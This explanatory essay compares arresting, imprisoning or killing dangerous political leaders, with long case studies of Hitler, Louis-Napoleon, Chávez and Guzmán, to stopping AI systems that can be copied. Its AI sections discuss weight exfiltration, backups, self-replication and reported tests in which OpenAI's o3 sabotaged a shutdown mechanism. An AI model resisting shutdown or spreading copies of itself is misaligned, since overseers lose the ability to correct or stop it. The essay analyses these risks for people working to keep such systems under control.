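# Arrest, imprisonment and assassination as ways to stop dangerous leaders, and whether they have an equivalent for an AI system that can be copied

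## What removing a leader does, and what makes an AI system copyable

Removing a leader or a system means ending its capacity to act. States have removed leaders they thought dangerous by arresting, trying, imprisoning, exiling or killing them. Scholars use the term "decapitation" for capturing or killing the head of a state or organisation in order to weaken it. For software, the corresponding acts are shutdown, which stops a program running, and deletion, which erases it.

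A government may dismiss an agitator as a crank, let him build a party and learn too late what he intended, but it can still send police or soldiers after him. Does a government that misjudges an AI system have a similar last resort? A common first answer is that somebody would switch the system off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats this as a natural objection to fears about AI and gives the usual reply, that shutting down artificial agents may be harder than it looks.

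An AI system might be harder to stop than a human leader for two reasons. The first is that it might resist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, and lists resisting shutdown among the possible results. The extreme case is a rogue AI, which acts against its operators' intentions and which they can no longer direct or switch off. According to the report, it is unclear whether the misbehaviour of existing systems foreshadows anything so serious. The second reason is that an AI system, unlike a person, can be copied, and this makes it harder to stop even if it doesn't resist.

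### What each method does to a leader

Removing a leader can do four things. It can stop him acting in person. It can cut him off from his followers, which often matters more, because he acts mostly through other people and needs to send orders and receive news. It can deter others from trying the same thing. And it can discredit him, so that his followers no longer want to obey him, even if his orders reach them.

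Removing a leader often has only some of these effects. Stalin's government expelled Leon Trotsky from the Soviet Union in 1929, and exile cut him off from the party and the army he had once led. He kept writing and organising supporters abroad until a Soviet agent killed him in Mexico in 1940.

| Method | Stops him acting | Cuts him off from followers | Deters others | Discredits him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
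| Arrest | While custody lasts | Yes, if guards control visits and messages | Little, unless punishment follows | Little by itself |
| Trial | Only through the custody that goes with it | No; an open court may give him an audience | If the next man expects a conviction too | If the public trusts the court and the evidence |
| Imprisonment | Until release or escape | As far as the prison controls letters and visitors | More when the sentence is long and certain | Depends on whether followers see a criminal or a victim |
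| Exile | Mostly at home | In part; money and messages cross borders | Weakly | Sometimes, if he comes to look irrelevant |
| Assassination | For good | For good | Uncertain; it may frighten followers or enrage them | Rarely, and it may make a martyr |

All five methods depend on a few physical facts. A leader has one body, which is in one place at a time, so a search ends when somebody finds him. What he knows and decides goes with that body. His speeches outlive him and his deputies may act in his name, but nobody can restore him from a record. He also ages, so a fifteen-year sentence takes up a large part of his working life, and a government that cannot reach him can sometimes wait. His successor is a different person, with other abilities and perhaps other aims, who has to win the followers over for himself.

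Removing a leader doesn't guarantee success. Jailers can release him, as Bavaria released Hitler in 1924, and his successor may be more capable or more brutal. But while he is in prison, he is not also free somewhere else.

### What an AI model consists of

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on how courts could tell one AI agent from another, says that "AIs lack bodies" and that a single conversation with a chatbot can move between chips in different parts of the world. An AI system still has a physical form, but it is less like a person than like a document and the machines that read it.

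The document is the model weights, a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that holds what the model has learned. *Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or roughly that many numbers. It is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

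Weights stored on a drive do nothing until an operator loads them into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). A program then uses the weights to process text and produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each running copy is called an instance, and many instances can run from identical weights. Switching one off ends a process on certain chips but leaves the stored files and the other instances unchanged.

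An instance also includes things the weights lack, such as the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved. Someone who copies an AI agent can therefore take the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation as well. Arbel and colleagues give this as one reason it is hard to tell which of two copies, if either, is the original.

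A backup is a stored copy of the weights from which an operator can restore a deleted model. Developers make many backups during ordinary training. They spread the work over many chips, with several groups of chips each holding the weights, and they save the weights at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) therefore exists in many copies before anyone releases or steals it. Deleting the finished model leaves those copies behind, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to another state that every one is gone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also committed to preserving its models' weights as a matter of policy. Arbel and colleagues report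 that it did so partly because of the safety risks of models that try to avoid shutdown.

### Why running a model takes fewer chips than training it

Only training needs an enormous data centre. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but run on a cluster of only a few. In *Train once, deploy many* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI give tens of thousands for training and a few dozen to run each instance. The two estimates for running a model differ by perhaps a factor of ten, probably in large part because of model size.

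*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), for example, describes a model with 284 billion parameters running on one server with four accelerator chips. The model produced about 89 tokens a second for a single user and about 1,330 a second in total for 64 users at once.

For larger models, two engineering papers allow a rough comparison between the chips used for training and those used for running a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for a South Korean government programme, gives a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for 688 billion parameters. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a model of 671 billion parameters running on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, in two servers of eight. The second model uses one thirty-second as many chips, and the H20 is much weaker than the B200. The models differ in design, so the ratio is only a guide.

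During training, the chips have to process trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjust the weights within a few months. To run the finished model, an operator needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to read the relevant ones for each new token. In the H20 case, *Think Before You Grid-Search* found that memory traffic, not arithmetic speed, limited how fast the model could generate text.

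The chips needed to run a trained model can still be expensive. iGeeksBlog reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. The weights would fit into the combined memory of eight of the largest current Nvidia chips, so the recommendation is probably meant for providers with many customers, and a determined user could manage with fewer. Most households couldn't afford even eight such chips, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group easily could.

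Once training ends, the developer can use the training chips to run copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies at once. That number depends on how much computing each copy uses. The paper estimates that if a developer has the model compute a hundred times longer on each request to get better answers, the number of copies falls by a factor of a hundred. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also expects fewer copies when each request uses more computing. Greater efficiency allows more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6 times.

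Every copy of an AI system that runs needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to own or rent the machine. Barnett is pessimistic about containing a dangerous model once it exists, but he also notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. An AI system includes both a file that fits on a drive and a machine that fills a building, and much of the disagreement over whether anyone could stop an AI depends on which part people have in mind.

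### Four ways in which copies arise

**Duplication by the owner** is routine. A company starts more instances when demand rises and stores the weights in several data centres. It normally has records of these copies, and a court or regulator can order it to stop running them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone else can copy them too.

**Restoration from backup** brings back a model after it has been shut down or deleted. It requires one surviving copy, suitable chips and a person who wants the model back, and it can happen months later. Until then, the backup uses no power for computation and sends no network traffic that might reveal it.

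**Theft** moves the weights to machines that their owner does not control. Exfiltration is the broader term for any such unauthorised transfer, whether by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. Barnett adds that a developer that has agreed to keep its model locked inside secure hardware may try to extract the weights itself, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider.

**Self-replication** means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help. The agent must obtain the weights, get access to enough chips and start the program there. An agent that only sends the weights out has exfiltrated them, and the copied file does nothing until a person or program loads it. Researchers use "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the fuller ability to acquire computing resources, spread to new servers and adjust to shutdown attempts. Barnett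 acknowledges that some systems with this ability might spread widely yet be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

Police can arrest a thief who steals an AI system, or an engineer who restores a forbidden backup. Arrest is harder to rely on if an agent replicates itself, because no one may have ordered it to, although somebody still owns the machine running the new copy.

A copy also differs from a human successor in that it starts with the same abilities as the original and does not have to win a struggle for power. It is less clear whether the copy counts as the same agent, which matters a good deal for deterrence. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess so that Betty can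 carry on. Penalizing one instance of a model could fail as a deterrent for either reason.

There is little evidence on how models treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the prompt made both statements together, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. A government that only wants to end the damage does not need to resolve how copies relate to one another, since it must stop any copy that does the damage, regardless of that copy's identity.

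### The single point of removal

A single point of removal is one person, place or component whose seizure or destruction ends the capacity to act, with no quick way to restore it. The definition has to apply to both a jailed politician and a program running on ten thousand computers.

Any claim about capacity must specify who has it and what it enables them to do. A leader's death ends his own capacity to command, but his party may still be able to win elections or plant bombs. Similarly, shutting down one instance of an AI model stops what that instance was doing, but may leave the model as capable as before.

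A single point of removal is a target whose loss is enough on its own to stop the whole system. If either of two copies can carry on without the other, neither is a single point of removal. A system can also have several such points. If all its copies depend on the same server for orders and the same account for computing time, losing either would stop them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that stopping one instance stops the rest only if they rely on it, and that spreading a system over many machines does not by itself put it beyond control. The point of removal may therefore be something the acting system depends on, such as a command server or a power supply, rather than the acting system itself.

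Removing a leader or an AI system fails if the lost capacity returns while the danger that prompted the removal is still present. The capacity can return because the prisoner is released, a spare takes over or somebody builds a replacement. How long it must be absent depends on the danger. A replacement that arrives within the hour defeats an attempt to halt a cyberattack, whereas a movement that needs ten years to find another leader may have missed its chance.

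A single point of removal may be out of reach. A dictator in a bunker is a single point of removal for his own power to command, even if no enemy can get to him. A data centre in a hostile country is also one if it holds the only copies of a model, running or stored.

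## Hitler's arrest, trial and imprisonment, 1923–1925

The police could easily find Adolf Hitler for more than a decade before he became chancellor of Germany in 1933. He lived in Munich, advertised his meetings on posters and went to prison twice. He stayed in politics because of a series of decisions by judges, ministers and police officials in Bavaria, the southern German state where he had built his party. In most of these decisions, one official favoured stricter action but another rejected it.

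### A short first sentence

In September 1921 Hitler and his followers broke up a meeting in Munich and attacked the speaker, Otto Ballerstedt, who wanted more independence for Bavaria. The judge Georg Neithardt sentenced Hitler to three months in prison. Hitler served one month, in the summer of 1922, and the authorities suspended the rest on condition of good behaviour.

Bavaria could also have expelled Hitler, who was an Austrian citizen. Franz Schweyer, the Bavarian interior minister, reportedly raised the idea with party leaders in 1922 and dropped it after the Social Democrat Erhard Auer objected on democratic grounds.

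According to Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923*, Hitler got permission for a party congress in January 1923 by promising the government that he would not attempt a coup. On 1 May he and his allies gathered a partly armed crowd on a Munich parade ground to oppose the trade unions. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and a conviction could have sent him back to prison for at least the two months left on his earlier sentence, but the case never came to trial. A committee of the Bavarian parliament later looked into whether the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, had blocked it. Ziegler lists Gürtner among the officials who supported Hitler.

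### The putsch

By the autumn of 1923 German money was nearly worthless and many Bavarians feared a communist uprising. The Bavarian government declared a state of emergency and gave almost dictatorial powers to Gustav von Kahr, a conservative former minister-president. Kahr worked with Otto von Lossow, who commanded the army in Bavaria, and Hans von Seisser, the head of the state police. All three wanted an authoritarian government in Berlin. Hitler wanted to march there and install one, as Mussolini had done in Rome the year before, and feared the three would act without him.

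On the evening of 8 November Kahr was speaking in a Munich beer hall when Hitler's men surrounded it. Hitler fired a shot to get silence, forced Kahr, Lossow and Seisser into a side room and made them agree, partly at gunpoint, to join a new national government. While Hitler was away dealing with trouble at an army barracks, his allies let the three men go. Before three in the morning the three had renounced the agreement and turned against the coup.

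The next day about 2,000 of Hitler's supporters marched through the city, and the state police stopped them with gunfire. Ziegler counts 20 dead: 15 putschists, four policemen and a bystander. The legal historian Koch, in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)*, counts 18, with two fewer putschists. One of the dead had been marching arm in arm with Hitler, who escaped with a dislocated shoulder. His companions drove him to a friend's villa in the village of Uffing. He meant to cross into Austria from there, but the police found him on 11 November and took him to the prison at Landsberg, west of Munich.

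The police caught Hitler after a two-day search. The Bavarian government also banned his party, the National Socialist German Workers' Party (NSDAP, or Nazi Party).

### Keeping the case in Munich

The national government wanted to try the putschists in Leipzig, the seat of Germany's highest court, the Reich Court. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)*, it intended to use an existing special court there for the protection of the republic. The Bavarian government insisted on a trial in Munich and got its way.

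The Bavarian government had a strong motive to keep the trial in Bavaria. Kahr had been defying Berlin for weeks and had kept Lossow in command after the national government dismissed him. Hitler was bound to argue that he had only attempted what Kahr, Lossow and Seisser were planning themselves, and a court outside Bavaria might have examined that claim closely.

The case therefore went to a People's Court, a special court that existed only in Bavaria. The revolutionary government had created these courts in 1918 to deal with looters and protect the revolution, and later governments used them against the revolutionaries. According to Koch, they restricted the rights of the defence and allowed no appeal. They passed about 31,000 judgments in five and a half years.

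Most legal scholars now think that these courts had become unconstitutional by 1924. Koch points out that the Reich Court and the national justice ministry disagreed at the time, and he finds the errors in the judgment more instructive than the argument over the court's legality. The ban on appeals mattered because it prevented any higher court from correcting those errors.

A trial in Leipzig might not have gone much worse for Hitler. The Reich Court convicted only one man after the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup in 1920, and gave him five years' fortress confinement, the same sentence Hitler later received. But the newer special court had a reputation for severity towards the right, and its members would have had less reason to protect Bavarian politicians.

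### The trial

The trial opened on 26 February 1924 with ten defendants, all charged with high treason. The most famous was Erich Ludendorff, a leading general of the First World War. Neithardt, who had sentenced Hitler to three months in prison in 1922, presided again.

Hitler spoke for about three and a half hours on the first day of the trial. The judge, Neithardt, let him lecture the court on world politics, blame Germany's defeat in the war on traitors at home and cross-examine Kahr, Lossow and Seisser almost as if he were the prosecutor. Neithardt interrupted when Hitler accused the German president of treason, but Koch found few other interruptions in the transcript. When Hitler got too loud, Neithardt said genially, "A little quieter, Herr Hitler, we can all hear very well."

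At his trial for treason, Hitler took responsibility for the coup but denied that it was a crime, arguing that the republic's founders had committed the real treason in 1918. In his closing speech, given in late March but titled *Hitler's Speech at the Putsch Trial (February 1924)* in translation, he said that his army was growing by the day and that its bands would become battalions, regiments and divisions. He added that the judges might find him guilty a thousand times, but history would acquit him.

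The prosecutor, Ludwig Stenglein, asked for eight years. But he also praised Hitler's courage as a soldier and his "German" convictions, and said that nobody could deny him respect as a man. The judgment credited all the defendants with purely patriotic and selfless motives. Koch notes that left-wing revolutionaries tried in the same years received no such warm words.

### How the court reached five years

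The usual penalty for high treason was life imprisonment. If a court found mitigating circumstances, it could instead impose fortress confinement for at least five years. This was an honourable form of custody, without forced labour, for offenders whose motives the court respected. On 1 April 1924 Hitler received the five-year minimum, less the time he had already spent in custody, and a fine of 200 gold marks. The court raised the prospect of parole after six months. It acquitted Ludendorff, and five of the other defendants left on parole at once.

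Neithardt's sympathies only partly explain the court's leniency. The court had two professional judges and three lay judges, and a conviction needed four of the five votes. The lay judges told Neithardt that they would convict Hitler only if he was promised parole, and two of them confirmed this in a letter to the prosecutors that July. Neithardt could have refused, but the trial might then have collapsed and the case gone to Leipzig after all.

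Some historians have said that the promise of parole was illegal because Hitler had been on probation when he attempted the coup. Koch thinks they have confused suspending a whole sentence, which German law did not yet allow for adults, with releasing a prisoner partway through one. He still considers the promise a grave mistake, because Hitler had shown no remorse and was likely to offend again. Hitler's closing speech makes that judgement hard to dispute.

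The court's treatment of Hitler's citizenship is harder to defend. The Law for the Protection of the Republic, passed in 1922, required courts to order the expulsion of foreigners convicted of such crimes. In his final statement, Hitler asked the court only that he not be expelled. The judges decided that the provision could not be meant for a man who thought and felt as German as Hitler did and had served four and a half years in the German army. The law contained no such exception. Koch quotes Alexander zu Dohna, a leading criminal lawyer of the day: "That is no longer justice, that is arbitrariness."

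Many people at the time saw the result as little better than an acquittal, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology *The Weimar Republic*. Liberal and Social Democratic newspapers called the trial a farce. Bavaria's justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, said in the Bayerisches Justizministerium's *Vor 100 Jahren begann der Hitler-Prozess* (2024) that the judiciary had played an inglorious part.

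### Landsberg

Hitler's confinement was comfortable. Peter Fleischmann, a historian and archivist who studied the prison's records, counted 330 visitors, according to the Durango Herald. He concluded that Hitler and his fellow Nazis lived far better than the socialists and communists who were serving what was formally the same kind of sentence for an earlier coup. Hitler's circle also smuggled letters past the censor. Hitler spent much of his time on the first volume of *Mein Kampf*, part memoir and part political programme.

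Hitler received hundreds of visitors in prison, so he was not fully cut off from his followers, but they fell out with one another almost as soon as he was gone. Shortly before his arrest he had put Alfred Rosenberg, the editor of the party newspaper, in charge. Rosenberg had little authority over the others, and within months the banned party had split into rival factions. One, in Munich, came under the control of two of Hitler's rougher associates, Hermann Esser and Julius Streicher. Another allied with Ludendorff and a separate nationalist party from northern Germany, while some northern Nazis rejected both. The factions even disagreed about whether to stand in elections.

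In July 1924 Hitler announced that he was giving up the leadership while he was in prison, and he asked his supporters to stop visiting. This makes the quarrels harder to interpret, because he may have found that he couldn't direct the movement from a cell, or he may have preferred not to take sides while his parole was under review. Either way, nobody else managed to keep the movement united.

In the Bavarian election of April 1924, held days after the verdict, the Völkischer Block, an alliance that stood in for the banned Nazi party, won 17 per cent of the vote, and 34 per cent in Munich. Ziegler attributes this to strong public sympathy for the putschists. In the national election that May, the Nazis and their northern allies won 6.5 per cent, but their share fell to 3 per cent in the December election.

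But much else had changed in those months. Germany had a stable currency again, and an international agreement, the Dawes Plan, had eased its reparations payments and brought in foreign loans. Extremists were losing support for reasons that had little to do with Hitler's imprisonment. In May 1928, when he had been free for more than three years and was in full control of his party, it won only 2.6 per cent of the vote. This suggests that his absence alone does not explain the party's poor result in December 1924.

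The quarrels are better evidence than the votes that the party depended on Hitler. Ludendorff was the obvious substitute because he was far more famous and had been acquitted, but he won only about 1 per cent of the vote when he ran for president in March 1925. In the previous section's terms, Hitler was a single point of removal for the movement's unity, but not for the discontent that supplied its voters.

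### Parole, and Austria's refusal

Hitler could apply for parole from 1 October 1924, and the prison's governor supported him. In a report quoted by History News Network, the governor said that Hitler neither smoked nor drank and had "submitted willingly to all restrictions." Good conduct in prison was a poor guide to what a politician would do after his release, especially one who had been allowed to write a book about his plans while he was there.

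The Munich police opposed Hitler's release because they expected him to resume his agitation. The prosecutors also opposed it. They had evidence of the smuggled letters and of links between the prisoners and a new paramilitary organisation that Ernst Röhm, one of the convicted putschists, was building outside. A Munich court still approved parole in September, but the prosecutors' appeal kept Hitler in prison for almost three more months, until Bavaria's highest court allowed his release. He left Landsberg on 20 December 1924, about thirteen months after his arrest and less than nine months after the verdict.

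Bavarian officials had meanwhile returned to the idea of deporting Hitler to Austria. The Munich court had refused to order his expulsion because he had served in the German army, but the state administration could still expel him if another country would admit him. On 11 October 1924 the Austrian government opposed the plan, arguing that he had lost his Austrian citizenship through that same service, according to Menzel's *Die kleine Machtergreifung*.

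In April 1925 Hitler applied to give up his Austrian citizenship, according to Menzel to avoid expulsion. Austria agreed within weeks, which left him stateless, and Germany had nowhere to send him. Without German citizenship, he also could not run for president. The German state of Brunswick, where Nazis shared power, made him a citizen by appointing him to an official post in February 1932, a few weeks before the presidential election.

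Expulsion might not have ended Hitler's political career, since Austria had its own Nazis and the border was only a couple of hours from Munich by train. But he could not easily have toured Germany giving speeches, which were most of what he had to offer at this stage.

### From party ban to speaking ban

Bavaria's government was less friendly to Hitler by the time he left prison. Heinrich Held, a Catholic conservative, had become minister-president in the summer of 1924, and Ziegler writes that the state's leaders soon became Hitler's fiercest opponents. Yet Held agreed to meet him in January 1925. Hitler promised to respect the law, and in February the government lifted the ban on his party.

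The promise was partly sincere. Hitler had learned from the putsch not to fight the army and the police, and he now meant to win power through elections, a course that Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte calls pseudo-legal. He still aimed for a dictatorship, but Held seems to have assumed that he had given up that aim when he changed his method.

On 27 February Hitler refounded the party before a crowd of several thousand in the beer hall where he had begun the putsch. He called on the quarrelling factions to reunite under him, and spoke of his enemies in such violent terms that the government banned him from speaking in public on 9 March. Most of the larger German states did the same, including Prussia, where well over half the population lived.

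The bans stopped Hitler from speaking in public, his greatest talent, but he could still address closed meetings of party members, write, appoint local leaders and settle disputes. He used the time to finish *Mein Kampf* and to bring the northern branches under his control. By the party's own figures, membership rose from about 27,000 at the end of 1925 to around 100,000 three years later. Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927 and Prussia in 1928, when the Nazis seemed too weak to justify the bans.

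The speaking bans may have held back the party's vote, but prosperity did too, and no one has found a convincing way to separate their effects. Both had ended by the time the Depression reached Germany. In September 1930 the party won 18 per cent of the vote and became the second largest in parliament.

### Did imprisonment fail?

Hitler's case can be read as evidence that imprisoning a political leader is useless or worse. He entered prison as a regional agitator whose coup had collapsed in a day, and left it known throughout Germany, with a book, a better strategy and no serious rival in his own movement. Ian Kershaw, a leading biographer of Hitler, traces his later supremacy on the nationalist right to his time in prison, according to History News Network. Hitler's absence helped him because his potential replacements discredited one another while he was away.

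Several of these gains came from the trial, the prison conditions and Hitler's early release rather than from imprisonment itself. His fame came largely from the trial, where the judge let him make speeches for hours. The easy conditions in prison did much to help him write the book. A rival's failure helps a prisoner only if he gets out while there is still a movement to take over. If Bavaria had kept Hitler in Landsberg, the collapse of his party would have counted as a success for imprisonment.

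I say a tool fails when officials apply it as the law provides and the danger continues anyway. If they stop applying it while it is still working, I count it as a tool they did not use. Hitler's imprisonment is mostly an example of the second case. For thirteen months he led no marches and held no meetings, and his followers could not agree on a substitute. A court then released him with nearly four years of his sentence left to serve.

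If Hitler had served his full five-year sentence, counting his time in custody before the trial, he would have been released in November 1928. That was less than two years before the election of September 1930, when the Depression brought the Nazi party millions of votes. He would have missed the years in which he rebuilt the party, and there might have been little left to lead, but he would have been free during the crisis that led to his rise. The eight years that the prosecutor requested would have kept him in prison until late 1931, when Germany had about five million unemployed and, as things actually went, a large Nazi party. A life sentence would have kept him in prison throughout the crisis, provided that every later government had enforced it.

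Koch writes that if the court had imprisoned Hitler for many years or for life, the Holocaust would very probably not have happened, and neither would the Second World War. He seems right about the Holocaust, at least if the sentence had been for life, because it is difficult to name another German politician who would have pursued it. It is less certain that imprisoning Hitler would have prevented the war, because many German nationalists wanted to overturn the peace settlement of 1919 and some were ready to use force.

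A more serious objection to calling imprisonment an unused tool is that the judges, ministers and jurors who would have had to use it admired Hitler or feared a scandal. A harsher sentence would have required a different court, which would have required a Bavarian government with less to hide. It may therefore be pointless to say that prison would have worked if officials had been willing to keep him there.

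I don't think the objection succeeds completely, because the officials were divided. The national government wanted the case in Leipzig, the prosecutors asked for a sentence three years longer and fought the parole, and the police wanted him out of the country. The law already provided for a life sentence and required expulsion, so none of these proposals was unusual. But relying on prison to stop a popular leader means relying on a long series of officials over many years, any of whom can let him out. After 1933 Hitler controlled the police and the courts, and the opponents who still hoped to remove him turned to trying to kill him.

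## Imprisoned leaders who returned to power and one who did not

Hitler left prison on parole. A prisoner can also get out through escape, a pardon, an amnesty or a court ruling that quashes the verdict. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte escaped from a French fortress in 1846 and became president of France two and a half years later. Hugo Chávez left a Venezuelan prison in 1994 because a new president dropped the case against him, and he won the presidency in 1998. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru, stayed in prison until he died.

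### Louis-Napoleon: exile, a life sentence and an escape

Louis-Napoleon was a nephew of the emperor Napoleon and the most active Bonaparte claimant to the French throne. On 30 October 1836 he tried to win over the garrison at Strasbourg with the help of an artillery colonel. Loyal troops arrested him within hours. King Louis-Philippe's government did not want to give a Bonaparte a public trial, so it put him on a ship to America. A Strasbourg jury acquitted his accomplices in January 1837, probably in part because the government had let their leader go.

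He returned to Europe within a year to see his dying mother in Switzerland. France demanded that the Swiss expel him, and he moved to London, where he published a book on Napoleonic ideas and planned another coup. On 6 August 1840 he landed near Boulogne with a few dozen men. The garrison again refused to join him.

This time the government tried him before the Chamber of Peers, the upper house of parliament, which sentenced him to life imprisonment on 6 October 1840. He was held in the fortress of Ham in northern France. Prison kept him away from soldiers, and both his coup attempts had depended on persuading a garrison to join him. But he could still write for newspapers and correspond with republican politicians, and in 1844 he published a pamphlet on ending poverty, which gave him a reputation as a friend of the workers. The government meanwhile added to his family's prestige by bringing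 his uncle's remains back to Paris for a state funeral in December 1840, ten weeks after sentencing him.

Only the king could release Louis-Napoleon, who asked for leave to visit his sick father in Florence and offered to come back afterwards. Ministers wanted him to ask for a pardon first, and he refused. On 25 May 1846, while builders were repairing the fortress, he shaved off his moustache, put on workman's clothes and walked out of the gate with a plank on his shoulder. His doctor told the guards that the prisoner was ill in bed, which gave Louis-Napoleon most of a day to reach Belgium. From there he returned to London.

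The escape may have mattered less than it seems. Louis-Napoleon played no part in the revolution that overthrew the monarchy in February 1848, and the new republic would probably have freed him if he had still been at Ham. It almost immediately released Armand Barbès, who was serving a life sentence for an uprising in 1839.

Louis-Napoleon had few organised followers in 1848, but every French voter knew his name. In the presidential election of 10 December he won about 5.4 million of 7.4 million votes. The constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row, and the National Assembly failed to pass an amendment to let him stand again. On 2 December 1851 his troops occupied Paris and arrested the leading deputies. He made himself emperor a year later and ruled until Prussia defeated him in 1870.

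### Chávez: a case that never reached a verdict

Chávez was a lieutenant colonel of paratroopers. On 4 February 1992 he and other officers tried to overthrow Venezuela's elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. The rebels took control in several cities, but Pérez escaped in Caracas and Chávez surrendered. The government then put him on live television to tell the remaining rebels to lay down their arms. He spoke for about a minute, accepted responsibility and said that the rebels had not achieved their aims "for now". Most Venezuelans had never heard of him. Many were angry about corruption and rising prices, and they saw an officer admit a failure and hint at another attempt.

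*How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) distinguishes plotters who are soldiers, who lose their weapons and men when the army expels them, from civilian politicians, whose public support typically survives their fall from office. Chávez began as a soldier and lost his troops when he was imprisoned, but the broadcast had won him public support by then, and visitors and journalists could still reach him in prison.

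Other officers attempted a second coup on 27 November 1992, and it failed too. Stokes (2023) says Chávez led both attempts, but Chávez was in prison during the second. His imprisonment kept the best-known leader out of that attempt but did not stop his allies from making it.

Rafael Caldera, a former president, had told Congress on the day of the first coup that one could hardly expect people to defend a democracy that left them hungry. He won the presidential election of December 1993. In March 1994 he ended the military prosecution of Chávez on the condition that Chávez leave the army. Many politicians supported the release, hoping it would calm the military. Chávez had spent a little over two years in custody.

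Chávez had no conviction when he ran for office, because Caldera stopped the case before the court reached a verdict. Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, an article by political scientists who have compiled a dataset of coup attempts, wrongly describes him as convicted.

At first he urged Venezuelans to boycott elections. He changed his mind in 1997, founded a party and won the presidency on 6 December 1998 with 56 per cent of the vote. A banking collapse in 1994 and a fall in the oil price in 1998 had helped discredit the older parties. Like Hitler during the Depression, he had been released early and so was free to campaign when voters wanted someone new.

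Venezuelans had other rebel officers to choose from. Francisco Arias Cárdenas led the rising in Maracaibo, which went better than the one in Caracas, and he also left prison in 1994. He ran against Chávez for president in 2000 and lost by more than 20 percentage points. Chávez held the office until he died in 2013.

### Guzmán: a sentence that lasted

Guzmán, a former philosophy professor, began his war against the Peruvian state in 1980. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that the conflict had killed about 69,000 people by 2000, and it attributed 54 per cent of the deaths reported to it to Shining Path. In 1982 the group stormed a prison in Ayacucho and freed more than 200 inmates, so any government that caught Guzmán had to expect a rescue attempt.

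A small police intelligence unit found Guzmán by watching a house in Lima and searching its rubbish, which contained medicine for his skin disease and the brand of cigarettes he smoked. It arrested him on 12 September 1992 along with his partner and deputy, Elena Iparraguirre. The police seized his organisation's records and caught many more of its leaders over the following months. President Alberto Fujimori's government displayed him to the press in a cage, wearing a striped uniform, and he shouted that his arrest was only a bend in the road. In October a military judge whose face was hidden sentenced him to life in prison, and the government held him on a naval base at Callao, near Lima.

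In isolation, Guzmán had far less contact with his organisation than Louis-Napoléon had at Ham or Hitler had at Landsberg. Shining Path was secretive and hierarchical, and its members treated his writings as doctrine, so there was no obvious second authority. By Peruvian counts, political violence killed roughly 3,000 people a year from 1990 to 1992, about half that many in 1993 and well under 1,000 in 1994.

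His capture was one of several causes. Village patrols had been driving the insurgents out of parts of the highlands for several years, and a law of May 1992 offered reduced penalties to members who surrendered, which several thousand people eventually used. In Lima, however, the bombing campaign had been getting worse until that summer. Such a fast reversal is hard to explain without the arrests in September and the months after.

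On 1 October 1993 Fujimori told the United Nations that Guzmán had written to him from prison asking for peace talks. Guzmán then repeated the request on Peruvian television. To win him over, the government had let him meet other captured leaders on the naval base. Some of his followers called the letter a forgery. The movement split between those who accepted his new position, many of them in prison, and a faction under Óscar Ramírez Durand that kept fighting until the army captured him in 1999.

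No peace agreement followed, and the appeal seems to have had a limited effect on the violence, since most of the drop in 1993 came before October. It may have contributed to the further fall in 1994, when members in the field had to decide whether they were still fighting for Guzmán or against his wishes. Fujimori did benefit, because voters narrowly approved his new constitution at the end of October 1993.

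An imprisoned leader can call off his followers if he has a reason to and they believe him. Killing Guzmán would have ruled this out. Peru's government could also decide when he spoke and to whom, which Bavaria never managed with Hitler.

In 2003 Peru's Constitutional Tribunal found the military trials of civilians unlawful, which annulled Guzmán's sentence and forced the state to try him again. The first retrial collapsed in 2004 when he and his co-defendants raised their fists and chanted slogans in court. A civilian court gave him a new life sentence in 2006. The authorities kept him in custody between trials, and no government wanted to release him. Sympathisers later formed a movement to campaign for an amnesty, but the electoral authorities refused to register it as a party.

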